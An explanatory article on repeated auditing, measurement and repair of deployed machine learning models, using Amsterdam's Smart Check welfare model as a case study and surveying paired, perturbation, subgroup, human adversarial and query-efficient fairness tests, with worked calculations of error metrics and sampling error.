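# Repeated auditing, measurement and repair of deployed machine learning models for fairness and robustness

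## The cycle of audit, measurement and repair, shown on Amsterdam's welfare model

A machine learning model is a computer program whose rules are derived from examples instead of written by a programmer. A developer gathers past cases with known outcomes, such as loans that borrowers did or did not repay, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its predictions fit those outcomes. An organisation then deploys the model by using it on new people, whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Banks use such models to assess mortgage applications, employers to sort job applicants, and welfare offices to select claims for closer inspection.

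Fairness has no single accepted definition. The textbook chapter *Fairness* gives the example of a group of people who bake a pie together. Equal slices, larger slices for those who did the baking, and larger slices for the hungry are each fair by some reasonable standard. Auditors of models measure something narrower. They pick a metric, such as the share of people whom the model wrongly singles out, and compare it between protected groups. Members of a protected group share a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which the law or the auditor forbids unfair treatment. The difference or ratio between two groups' results is called a disparity. Robustness is how well a model keeps its performance when inputs are altered or the population changes. The two properties overlap, because a model that treats groups alike in one population may not do so in another.

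A model can score well on its training examples by fitting quirks specific to them. Developers therefore keep some labelled examples out of training and test the model on these held-out data to estimate how well it will work on the people it will later assess. The less the held-out data resemble those people, the less reliable the estimate. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a guide for the city's own developers, describes the test set as a representative set of cases and warns that the population a model is used on does not always resemble the development sample.

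A single test at launch misses drift, which is change over time in the population, the labels or the model itself that alters the model's performance. A recession brings different people to a welfare office, and a new rule changes what counts as an error in an application. Statistical comparisons of new data with old can detect some of this, but only if they continue after launch. Retraining on newer data produces a different model, so the old test results no longer apply, and the newer data may carry the old model's mistakes. *Fairness* gives the example of police who patrol areas chosen using a crime model, find more crime there because they look harder, and so supply skewed data for the next version. A launch test can also miss differences between users, since staff in another office may follow the model's output more readily than staff in the trial.

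Organisations that take fairness and robustness seriously work in rounds of four steps. First, they or an outside party audit the model, which means testing it in a structured way against stated expectations. Second, they measure the failures group by group. Third, they apply a mitigation, a change to the data, the training or the decision rule meant to reduce a measured failure. Finally, they re-test the model and use the result to decide whether to do another round.

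Outsiders can seldom see how a deployed model is audited and repaired. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency based on five years of real decisions, describes the evidence on how deployed public-sector systems behave inside their organisations as limited. The city of Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and the French social security agency CNAF confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias. Amsterdam, by contrast, audited its welfare model, Smart Check, several times. In 2023 it answered a public records request with code and documentation, and it later supplied test results, so the model is unusually well documented.

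### Smart Check and its training data

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank statements, summon the applicant and in some cases visit the home unannounced. Payments may be late during an investigation. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a story that Lighthouse Reports produced with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Officials wanted to run fewer investigations, find real errors in a larger share of them, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. One internal document projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 residents spared debt collection.

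The model flagged applications for investigation, but city employees decided who received benefits. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, one enforcement employee checks whether a flagged application merits investigation, another investigates it, and an employee of a different department makes the decision. An unnecessary flag could still expose someone to an investigation.

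Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that builds its score largely by adding up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised or lowered the score. Its 15 inputs, or features, included previous benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to leave out proxies, which are features such as postal codes that look harmless but correlate with a protected characteristic. Removing only the characteristic itself achieves little, as the city's handbook explains with an invented example. A school drops nationality from its admissions model but still admits hardly any foreign applicants, because the postal code carries much the same information.

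The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, which created two problems. First, the labels recorded city staff's judgement of whether a case was "investigation worthy", which the city admitted was open to interpretation. If staff had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could repeat those mistakes systematically. Second, the data covered only people who had already been investigated. More than 50% of them were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas the old process flagged only around 7% of the beneficiary population.

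That 7% counts the people whom caseworkers picked out, rightly or wrongly, so it is not a base rate, the share of a group that truly has the property the model predicts. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients and advocates, put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%, but fraud is a narrower category than "investigation worthy". Neither number gives the true rate among live applicants, though both suggest that it was far below the training data's 50%.

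### Four metrics from one table of errors

To measure errors, the city compared the model's output with the judgement of human investigators in a confusion matrix, a table with four cells. True positives (TP) are applications that the model flagged and that did merit investigation. False positives (FP) are flagged applications that did not. True negatives (TN) are unflagged applications that merited no investigation, and false negatives (FN) are those that the model should have flagged and missed. Dividing the cells in different ways gives different metrics. Lighthouse Reports worked out four of them for the city's original model, before any repair:

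| Metric | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging rate | (TP + FP) / everyone in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | FP / (TP + FP) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | FP / everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |

The model flagged about 346 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, 137 of them wrongly, and about 530 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, 177 of them wrongly. Non-Dutch applicants fared worse by the flagging rate, the false positive share (wrong flags as a share of all applicants in the group) and the false positive rate (wrong flags as a share of applicants with nothing wrong in their files). The false positive rate was 44% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch applicants.

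The false discovery rate, by contrast, was higher for Dutch applicants. About four in ten flags on Dutch applicants were mistakes, compared with one in three for non-Dutch applicants. A defender of the model could quote this figure alone and conclude that the model was, if anything, biased against Dutch applicants.

Names for these metrics vary, so readers of audit documents need to check the formula. Lighthouse Reports uses "statistical parity" for equal flagging rates. The city's handbook labels the formula for the flagging rate "Positive Predictive Value", which normally means the share of flagged people who are true cases.

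### Why the metrics conflict

The disagreement comes from the groups' different base rates. The false positive share is the number of wrongly flagged people divided by the whole group, while the false positive rate is the same number divided by only those who should not be flagged. Dividing the share by the rate gives the proportion of the group that merited no investigation, which is 13.70 / 25.86, or about 53%, for Dutch applicants and 17.68 / 43.88, or about 40%, for non-Dutch applicants. The implied base rates are 47% and 60%.

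One further quantity connects everything. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of true cases that the model flags, and here it comes to about 44% for Dutch and 59% for non-Dutch applicants. Write p for the base rate. In a group of N people there are p × N true cases, of which the model flags p × N × TPR. Every correct flag comes with FDR / (1 − FDR) wrong ones, because a fraction FDR of all flags is wrong and the rest are right. Multiplying gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that number by the (1 − p) × N people who should not be flagged gives the false positive rate:

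FPR = p / (1 − p) × FDR / (1 − FDR) × TPR

For Dutch applicants, the right-hand side is 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44, or about 0.26. For non-Dutch applicants, it is 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59, or about 0.44, and both results match the table.

If a developer equalised the false discovery rate and the true positive rate between the groups, the base rates would still differ, and the first factor alone would make the false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants about 1.67 times the rate for Dutch applicants. The only exceptions are a model that makes no wrong flags and one that never flags a true case. This gives the theorem that the metrics cannot all be equal across groups when base rates are unequal and prediction is imperfect.

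A shorter proof covers the four metrics in the table. The false positive share equals the false positive rate times (1 − p). If two groups have different base rates but the same false positive rate, their false positive shares must differ, unless the model makes no wrong flags. But the false positive share also equals the flagging rate times the false discovery rate, so these three metrics can each be equal across groups with different base rates. The false positive rate and the true positive rate then differ between the groups.

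This analysis assumes that the labels are correct. The 60% rate of "investigation worthy" labels among non-Dutch applicants may partly reflect how investigators judged them, and the confusion matrix cannot be used to separate that effect from a real difference between groups.

### The city's choice of metric

Since the metrics could not all be equal, the city had to decide which one mattered. Its handbook adapts a decision tree from Aequitas, an open-source audit toolkit from the University of Chicago. The first branch depends on whether the concern is who is selected or who suffers errors. Later branches depend on whether the developers trust the labels and whether the intervention is punitive or assistive. An investigation is punitive, so the relevant errors are wrong flags. The remaining choice is whether to measure them as a share of everyone (the false positive share), of the people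 flagged (the false discovery rate), or of the people who did not deserve a flag (the false positive rate).

Amsterdam chose the false positive share, which measures wrongly flagged people as a share of everyone in a group. Officials had considered how an unfounded investigation affects a person and wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it had more to do with how efficient the predictions were than with the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

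The choice is defensible, but it can hide a difference in how the model treats applicants whose files contain no errors. By the identity and the base rates above, a model that wrongly flagged 15% of each group would flag 37% of the non-Dutch applicants with error-free files and 28% of the Dutch ones, because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants have error-free files. Somebody who thinks that fairness is owed above all to people who have done nothing wrong would prefer the false positive rate. The city preferred it for another of its models, which selected addresses for investigation. According to the account on openresearch.amsterdam, the city gave priority there to the cases in which an investigation was not warranted.

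The false positive share is easier to measure in practice than the false positive rate. An auditor can calculate it by checking the flagged applications and counting the group's members. The false positive rate also requires reliable information about unflagged people, who are rarely investigated once a model is in use. One weakness is that the route through the tree to the false positive share assumes that the developers trust their labels, and Amsterdam had acknowledged that its labels were subjective.

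### The first test and the reweighting

The audit step of the first round was a pre-pilot, in which the city ran the trained model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications that the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results, from May 2022, were poor. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

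The city made the same measurement on its caseworkers, which developers rarely do before deploying such a system. It needed this comparison to tell whether the model made matters better or worse. The caseworkers' errors fell more on women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the model's pattern. Overall, Lighthouse Reports judged the model more biased against vulnerable groups than the process it was to replace.

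The team tried to correct only the disparities by nationality, and did so by reweighting the training data. Among applicants labelled "investigation worthy", those with a Western nationality counted for more and those with a non-Western nationality for less. The reverse applied to the remaining applicants. A formula sets the size of such weights, which weaken the link between nationality and the label before training starts.

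The repair appeared to work when the model was re-tested. Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive shares, as did Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, told the journalists that the fairness result allowed the project to continue.

The gap in the false discovery rate, however, grew substantially after the reweighting. Full-time parents, whom the original model already wrongly flagged more often than other applicants, fared even worse relative to them. The disparity between men and women remained. The city's own bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children, so its staff could not have noticed the change for parents.

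Lighthouse Reports treats such side effects as mathematically guaranteed, and writes that reducing bias under one definition will always increase it under another. That goes beyond the theorem, which rules out equality on every metric at once. It does not rule out progress on every metric at once. An invented improvement to the original model shows this. Suppose that, per 1,000 people in each group, a more accurate version cuts wrong flags on non-Dutch applicants from 177 to 150 and raises correct flags on Dutch applicants from 209 to 300, with everything else the same. The gaps between the groups, in percentage points, then change as follows:

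| Metric | Gap in the original model | Gap after the invented improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging rate | 18.5 | 6.7 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 11.4 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 1.3 |

All four gaps shrink, even though the base rates are still 60% and 47%. The example depends on better predictions, which are often the hardest thing to obtain and which reweighting alone does not provide. So the growth of the false discovery gap in Amsterdam is a result for this particular repair. A team that regards that growth as inevitable has no reason to look for a better repair.

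Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also objected, writing to officials that equal treatment of migrants as a whole would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain postal codes. The results the city later shared with journalists don't show whether these smaller groups were treated equally, because they divide applicants by one characteristic at a time.

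The Participation Council's comments led the developers to use fewer variables and to drop age. In March 2022 the council nevertheless called for an end to the experiment, which it considered disproportionate given how few applications were fraudulent. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved, and the city went ahead.

### The live pilot

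From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 incoming applications, and its flags now had consequences. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, so the nationality bias that the city had repaired returned in the opposite direction. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, too.

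Smart Check also failed at its main task. The number of investigations rose, although the city had wanted to reduce it, and the chance that an investigation would find a problem barely changed from the old process. The 20% gain in accuracy from the internal tests did not appear in practice.

The public Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry, last changed in September 2025, still gives the position from before the pilot, that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

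### What explains the reversal

The pilot probably produced too many flags because the threshold of 0.56 was too low for the live population. Wrong flags far outnumbered missed cases, at a higher ratio than in earlier tests. A model trained on data in which more than half the cases are positive tends to give scores that are too high where positives are rare. Lighthouse Reports considers this part of the failure easy to repair by raising the threshold.

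Nobody has established why the bias changed direction. A threshold that is too low produces too many flags, but does not by itself explain why they fell disproportionately on women and Dutch applicants. The applicants of summer 2023 may have differed from those of 2021 and 2022 in ways that affected the groups unequally, which would be drift. The reweighting may have overcorrected in a population with different base rates, but it targeted nationality, so it explains the change between men and women less well. The pilot's pattern also resembles that of the caseworkers, so the way staff judged the flagged cases might have contributed, but staff also judged the pre-pilot cases and found the opposite pattern.

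Chance may also explain at least part of the result. Lighthouse Reports gives no margin of error for the 22%, and how plausible chance is depends on the share of people wrongly flagged as well as the ratio between women and men. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher share among women would be a difference of about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. If it had wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the same ratio would be a difference of 2.8 standard errors, and chance would be a poor explanation.

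European data protection law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of manipulation but could not exclude it. The city could not reproduce its own division of the data into training and test sets, and its figures for the reweighted model differ from those in its earlier bias report by more than rounding would explain. It is also unclear which dataset the confusion matrices for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants come from. The ratio of the two groups' false positive shares, 1.29, fits the 30% disparity from the pre-pilot, but the base rates of 47% and 60% look more like those in the training data.

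Accounts of the pilot differ. The Algorithm Register places it between April and July 2023, not June and August. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old screening, so there were no parallel results to compare. According to the Pulitzer Center story, a human reviewed the same applications. The second difference matters because, with caseworkers' decisions on the same applicants, the city could have checked whether the applicants had changed or only the model's errors.

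De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. But they could not say with certainty that it did not discriminate, and real applicants were bearing the consequences. Rutger Groot Wassink, who ran social affairs for the city, told the council in late November 2023 that the pilot would stop. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Screening went back to the caseworkers, whose decisions the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

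## Adversarial testing: how failures are found

Amsterdam's analysts compared only the groups they had thought of, and so missed that Smart Check wrongly flagged parents more often than other applicants. Adversarial testing is the deliberate search for inputs or groups on which a model fails, including ones that nobody suspected. Testers have five main methods, each with its own blind spots:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
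|---|---|---|---|
| Paired test | Two inputs that differ in one trait or detail | Pairs in which the output changed | Disparities that arise from features both versions share |
| Perturbation test | Inputs with noise, blur, typos or worst-case changes | Loss of accuracy, overall and by group | Kinds of damage that nobody tried |
| Subgroup search | Labelled examples and a list of their properties | Groups with high error rates | Groups outside the list, or too small to judge |
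| Human adversarial testing | A working model and people who try to make it fail | Concrete failures | How common the failures are |
| Query-efficient audit | A pool of inputs and limited access to the model | An estimate of one metric, with a range | Everything except that metric |

### Paired and metamorphic tests

Paired tests are older than machine learning. The textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* describes how the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés identical except for the name. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

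The general form is metamorphic testing, a method for programs whose correct output is hard to specify. The tester states how a certain change in the input should affect the output, then looks for violations. *GenFair* (2025) gives the example of a sorting program, which should return the same list when its input is reversed. Changing the name on a résumé should not change the decision (a fairness test), and neither should a spelling mistake (a robustness test). Some tests allow the output to change in only one direction. For example, an extra unpaid debt may lower a credit score but should never raise it.

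These tests need no labels, which is a great advantage when the labels are as doubtful as Amsterdam's. But a model that rejects everybody passes them. The number of possible tests also grows exponentially with the number of traits and wordings combined, so Giramata, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Fairness Testing in Large Language Models*, rank the relations by how diverse their test sentences are and run the highest-ranked first.

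Most paired tests check only whether a model uses the trait directly. Bertrand and Mullainathan held even the applicant's neighbourhood constant, and *Testing discrimination in practice* concludes that such designs probably underestimate how much irrelevant characteristics affect decisions. Nationality was not among Smart Check's inputs, for example, so a test that changed only nationality would have found no difference in any pair, although the original model flagged non-Dutch applicants far more often than Dutch ones.

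### One paired test, from template to verdict

Many recent paired tests examine language models. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 of them as screeners of job applicants. Each prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager, gave it a job posting and one candidate profile, and asked for a one-word answer, yes or no, on whether to invite the candidate to a telephone interview. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. Only the names differed, one drawn from a list of distinctively Black names and the other from a list of distinctively White names. They created four pairs for each of 6,006 real US job postings, 24,024 pairs in total.

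GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 of 24,024 pairs. It answered yes only for the candidate with the White-sounding name in 953 pairs, and only for the candidate with the Black-sounding name in 443. The gap in callback rates is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain the gap. It uses only the pairs with different answers, because the others carry no information about its direction. If race made no difference, the two counts, b and c, should be about equal. The test statistic is

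χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the model fails. Because the four pairs for a posting are not independent, Gao and colleagues recalculated the gap on random resamples of whole postings. This gave a 95% range of 1.82 to 2.43 points, so the model still fails.

GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, passes, with counts of 871 and 904 (χ² of about 0.6). But it gave different answers in 7.4% of pairs, compared with 5.8% for the older model. The differences cancelled out between the groups, but individual candidates still gained or lost an interview when only the name changed. The design cannot separate the effect of race from sensitivity to any change of name, because it has no pairs with two White-sounding names.

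None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured White-sounding names. Nine significantly favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3 points, although two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for testing 14 models.

The result can also depend on which output the tester examines. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. They asked five language models for a salary estimate, a list of suitable jobs and a short recommendation. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a recruiter, estimated $899 more on average for the male version. In the test by Gao and colleagues, the same model invited women to interview more often than men, by 1.85 points.

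The two studies also signalled gender differently. Keita and colleagues included gendered descriptions in their résumés, such as "technical lead" for a man and "people manager" for a woman. To isolate the effect of the name, title and pronouns, they gave both versions of 300 résumés the same descriptions. Where they could detect that effect, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the salary gap. A tester who varied the descriptions too and attributed the whole gap to gender would have overstated the effect of the name, title and pronouns.

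An employer should test the output it uses, and the whole chain if one model's output feeds another. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found that language models word a résumé summary slightly differently depending on the candidate's name, and that the wording makes later hiring judgements less stable. The study used a large sample to try to catch rare effects that small audits miss.

Writing matched résumés by hand is slow, and every retrained model needs a new test. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) uses language models to write neutral résumés and then variants that change one demographic trait at a time. This makes frequent testing practical, but someone still has to check that the variants differ in nothing else.

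### Paired tests of single decisions

A reviewer cannot tell from a group-level gap which decisions to reopen. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) presents a tool that scores every applicant twice, once as they are and once with sex, race and age set to a baseline meant to represent the advantaged group. The tool flags a decision as flipped if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Barach had no access to a commercial hiring system and instead trained a simple model on the Adult dataset, which contains US census records. An income above $50,000 stood in for a successful application.

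The size of the change in score identified flipped decisions with an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.963. AUC here is the probability that a random flipped decision ranks above a random unflipped one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking people by membership of a disadvantaged group reached only 0.672. This comparison favours the change in score, because the same double scoring defines which decisions count as flipped. Closeness to the threshold, which ignores protected traits, reached 0.883. The gain for reviewers is more persuasive, since checking the 5% of decisions with the largest changes found 55% of the applicants who would have received a favourable decision but for their protected traits, while checking by group membership found 6%.

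Women received favourable decisions at only 0.078 times the rate men did. Barach then replaced every flagged decision with its counterfactual, and the ratio rose to 0.449, still far below the 0.80 that US regulators use as a rule of thumb. Barach attributes the remaining gap to education and working hours, which also correlate with sex and which the correction did not change.

According to the published percentages, the tool flagged 8.0% of decisions, changing 0.9% from rejections to acceptances and 7.1% from acceptances to rejections. The model had originally accepted 12.8% of applicants, so more than half of them were now rejected. Nearly all of these were men, since the model had accepted very few women. The ratio therefore rose partly because the corrected system accepted far fewer men.

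### Perturbation tests and the Two-Face audit

A perturbation test damages the input and measures how much accuracy falls. Random noise, blur and typos show how ordinary damage affects the model. A worst-case test searches for the most harmful change to an input x, meaning the change δ that makes the model's error on x + δ as large as possible while the size of δ stays below a limit ε. With images, the limit might be that no pixel changes by more than 8 of its 255 brightness steps. With text, it might be two altered letters. The limit has to be tight enough that the correct answer stays the same, otherwise the model may be right to change its answer. The most effective searches use the model's internal calculations, which outsiders can seldom access. Failing to find a harmful change does not prove that none exists.

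*Two-Face* (Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues, 2021) combined this kind of test with a comparison of groups. It audited the commercial face recognition services Amazon Rekognition, Microsoft Azure Face and Face++. Each service predicted gender and age, and in one collection also whether the person was smiling. An age within four years counted as correct.

The photographs came from three collections. CelebSet has 1,600 pictures of 80 celebrities, split equally between Black and White men and women. From FairFace the team drew 7,000 pictures, covering men and women of seven ethnic groups, and the Chicago Face Database supplied 597 studio portraits. The team damaged copies of the pictures using GIMP, a free image editor. One filter added coloured grain like that of an old camera, and another scattered pixels to imitate a dirty or zoomed-in surveillance camera. A third, for the studio portraits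 only, imitated newspaper print. The table gives some of the gaps in gender accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups, in percentage points:

| Service | Pictures | Filter | Gap on originals | Gap on damaged copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | CelebSet | Coloured grain | 1.0 | 36.3 |
| Amazon | CelebSet | Coloured grain | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Amazon | FairFace | Coloured grain | 10.0 | 73.6 |
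| Microsoft | Chicago | Newspaper print | 1.0 | 11.5 |
| Face++ | Chicago | Newspaper print | 21.3 | 93.3 |

A fairness test on the clean CelebSet pictures would have found almost nothing wrong with Microsoft's service. With grain added, the service was 36 points less accurate for Black people than for White women. East Asian men fared worst in one of the two largest gaps, and Black women in the other.

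Amazon's small gap on CelebSet is not evidence of fairness, because its service failed on almost everyone, finding a face in only 20 of the 1,600 grainy pictures. Jaiswal and colleagues evidently counted undetected faces as wrong answers, so the gaps combine failures to find a face with failures to classify it. They also tried only one strength of each filter per collection, and had to choose weaker settings for the smaller pictures because even people could not recognise the faces at higher ones.

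Jaiswal and colleagues also repeated a 2020 audit on the undamaged CelebSet pictures. Accuracy on age had fallen by 17 points for Amazon and 21 for Microsoft, while Microsoft's smile detection had improved by 13 points. The team suspected that repairs to one task had harmed another, but could not confirm this without access to the models.

### Searching for the worst subgroups

In subgroup search, a program looks for the groups to examine instead of taking them from the tester. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a part of the data whose average error exceeds the whole population's by a set margin and whose members are similar enough for a person to interpret. The search has to run on held-out data.

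The number of candidate groups grows quickly with the number of traits used to define them. With ten yes-or-no traits, each of which a group definition can require, exclude or ignore, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible definitions. The model will appear to perform poorly on some of those groups by chance alone.

In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) propose a way to check whether error rates differ between test examples with and without a given property, such as a long question. They split the examples in half and compare the error rates in the first half. They then shuffle the property labels among the examples many times to learn how large a difference chance can produce. A property passes if its difference is larger than chance would explain and the second half shows a difference of at least ten points in the same direction.

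A language model answered 160 questions that required it to look up codes in linked tables. It erred on 65% of the questions that needed a long chain of lookups and on 7.5% of the others. A search of the first half of the questions had found this difference, which was 67 percentage points in that half and 48 in the second.

On samples from two public benchmarks, the existing search program SliceLine found groups with high error rates, but the check confirmed none of the properties the team had chosen to test. But in simulations with samples of these sizes, the check confirmed a real difference of ten points less than 4% of the time, and it reached a confirmation rate of 80% only for differences of about 36 points or more. If an organisation searches a few hundred examples for unfairly treated subgroups and finds none, it has therefore learned little about whether moderate disparities exist.

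Another obstacle is that someone has to label which examples belong to a group. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) had a program choose which errors an annotator should examine. On several groups in a toxic-comment dataset, it reached competitive accuracy with only 2–10% of the group labels. It is hard to say how well such tools work in general because, as *HiBug2* (2025) points out, there is no true list of error slices to compare their output with and no standard way to evaluate them.

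### People who try to make the model fail

Automated tests explore only the changes that somebody has programmed, whereas people can draw on their knowledge of a dialect, a disability or a local custom. In human adversarial testing, organisers give participants a working model and a definition of failure. The participants see the model's response to each input and keep revising the input until the model fails. Other people then check that the failure is genuine, since a good model can get an ambiguous question wrong. The developers may train a new model on the failures, and the next round of participants tries to make that model fail. Facebook researchers and their collaborators used three such rounds to build Adversarial NLI, a test of whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another.

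A bias bounty offers the public prizes for finding a model's failures, much as software companies pay for reports of security flaws. The organiser publishes the model or gives entrants access to it, states which harms count and sets a deadline. Judges then score the entries by published rules, which may cover the severity of the harm, the number of people affected and the quality of the evidence.

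Twitter held an early bias bounty in 2021 on a model it had used to crop photographs. Bogdan Kulynych won the first prize of $3,500 by generating artificial faces and altering them to raise the scores the model gave them. The alterations tended to make the faces younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. However, bounties depend on who enters, so groups with few members among the entrants may get little attention. Prizes also reward striking failures over common, dull ones.

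### Why found failures do not give a failure rate

The number of failures found in adversarial testing does not show how often a model fails in normal use, because testers look for inputs that cause failures. Suppose a model misreads 1% of ordinary messages but 40% of those in a certain dialect, and one message in a thousand is in that dialect. A tester who notices the weakness and sends 1,000 dialect messages will collect about 400 failures, but the overall failure rate in normal use is about 1.04%. A team that never tests the dialect will report a rate of 1%, which is close to the overall rate but far below the 40% for people who write in that dialect.

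If testers pick inputs at random with known probabilities, they can correct for picking some kinds more often by giving those results less weight. This correction is not possible for a bounty, because nobody knows the probability that an entrant will think of a particular sentence. For the same reason, comparing rounds by the number of failures is unreliable. Testers may find fewer failures in the second round because the model is better, or because they are less skilled or have less time.

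### Outside audits with few queries

Outside auditors who want a rate can usually treat the model only as a black box, sending inputs and seeing outputs. They may have to pay for every query. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, ask how few queries are enough. In their formal problem, a company has a model h that answers yes or no for each person x. The auditor knows the population and the class of models to which h belongs, but not which member of the class it is. The aim is to estimate the difference in the rate of positive decisions,

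μ(h) = P(h(x) = yes | group 1) − P(h(x) = yes | group 0)

to within an error of ε. Random sampling needs a number of queries proportional to 1/ε², so halving the permitted error quadruples the cost.

After each answer in Yan and Zhang's method, the auditor rules out every model in the class that would have answered differently. The auditor then chooses the query that minimises the number of further queries needed in the worst case. Once the highest and lowest values of μ among the remaining models differ by at most 2ε, the auditor stops and reports the midpoint, which is within ε of the true value.

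The result is also "manipulation-proof", meaning that the estimate still holds if the company, after the audit, switches to any other model in the class that gives the same answers on the audited inputs. A random sample does not guarantee this. Suppose a group has 200 members, the auditor has checked 100, and the class allows every possible pattern of answers. The company can keep those 100 answers and change the rest, which moves the group's rate by up to 50 percentage points.

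The guarantee holds only if the population stays the same, the company's model belongs to the assumed class, and the company gives auditors the same answers as customers. It covers only the difference in positive decisions, not error rates. Finding the best sequence of queries is computationally infeasible in general, so Yan and Zhang add a faster randomised method that may need more queries. For sufficiently complex classes of models, they prove that random sampling is close to the best possible.

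For language models, *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) replaces the known class with small stand-in models. It trains two to match the answers seen so far, one with the largest possible disparity and the other with the smallest. It then queries the language model on the inputs where the two stand-ins disagree most. It measures disparity as the difference between groups in AUC, here the chance that the model ranks a true case above a false one.

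On a hate-speech model with deliberately added bias, this method took an average of 144 queries to come within 0.02 of the true disparity, compared with 5,956 for random sampling balanced across groups. The reduction was smaller on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which scored short biographies by occupation, from 1,748 queries to 340. The method needs a lot of computing and a large pool of inputs with known answers and group labels. When the two stand-ins are very different from the audited model, the range between them is only a guide, and it contained the true disparity less often for GPT-4.1-mini than for the hate-speech model.

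## Measurement: turning findings into numbers that can be compared

To learn whether a repair worked, a team needs to measure the same thing the same way before and after it. The team has to decide which outcome to count, which groups to compare, whether to subtract or divide their rates, which cut-off score turns the model's output into a decision, and which people to test on. Changing any of these choices between rounds can change the result even if the model is the same, so a careful team writes them down before measuring.

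The measured outcome should be the event that matters to the people affected, such as the wrong flags that Amsterdam counted. The list of groups matters just as much, because a team cannot track harm to a group it left out, as Amsterdam did with parents.

Two groups' error rates can be compared by subtracting them, which gives a difference in percentage points, or by dividing them, which gives a ratio. The ratio depends on whether the team counts the people who were wrongly flagged or those who were not. The original Smart Check model wrongly flagged 13.70% of Dutch and 17.68% of non-Dutch applicants, a ratio of 1.29, which looks serious until the same results are expressed as the shares not wrongly flagged, 86.30% and 82.32%, whose ratio of 0.95 looks trivial. The difference is about 4 points either way, but a difference can make rare harms look small. If a model wrongly accuses 0.1% of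 one group and 0.5% of another, the difference is only 0.4 points, although members of the second group face five times the risk. Publishing both groups' rates lets readers calculate either the difference or the ratio.

### Sampling error and small groups

Suppose a hiring model selects 300 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 250 of 1,000 in another. The selection rates are 30% and 25%, the ratio is 0.83 and the gap is 5 points. Another 2,000 applicants would have produced slightly different rates. The standard error measures how much the gap typically varies between samples:

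SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂) = √(0.30 × 0.70/1,000 + 0.25 × 0.75/1,000) ≈ 0.020

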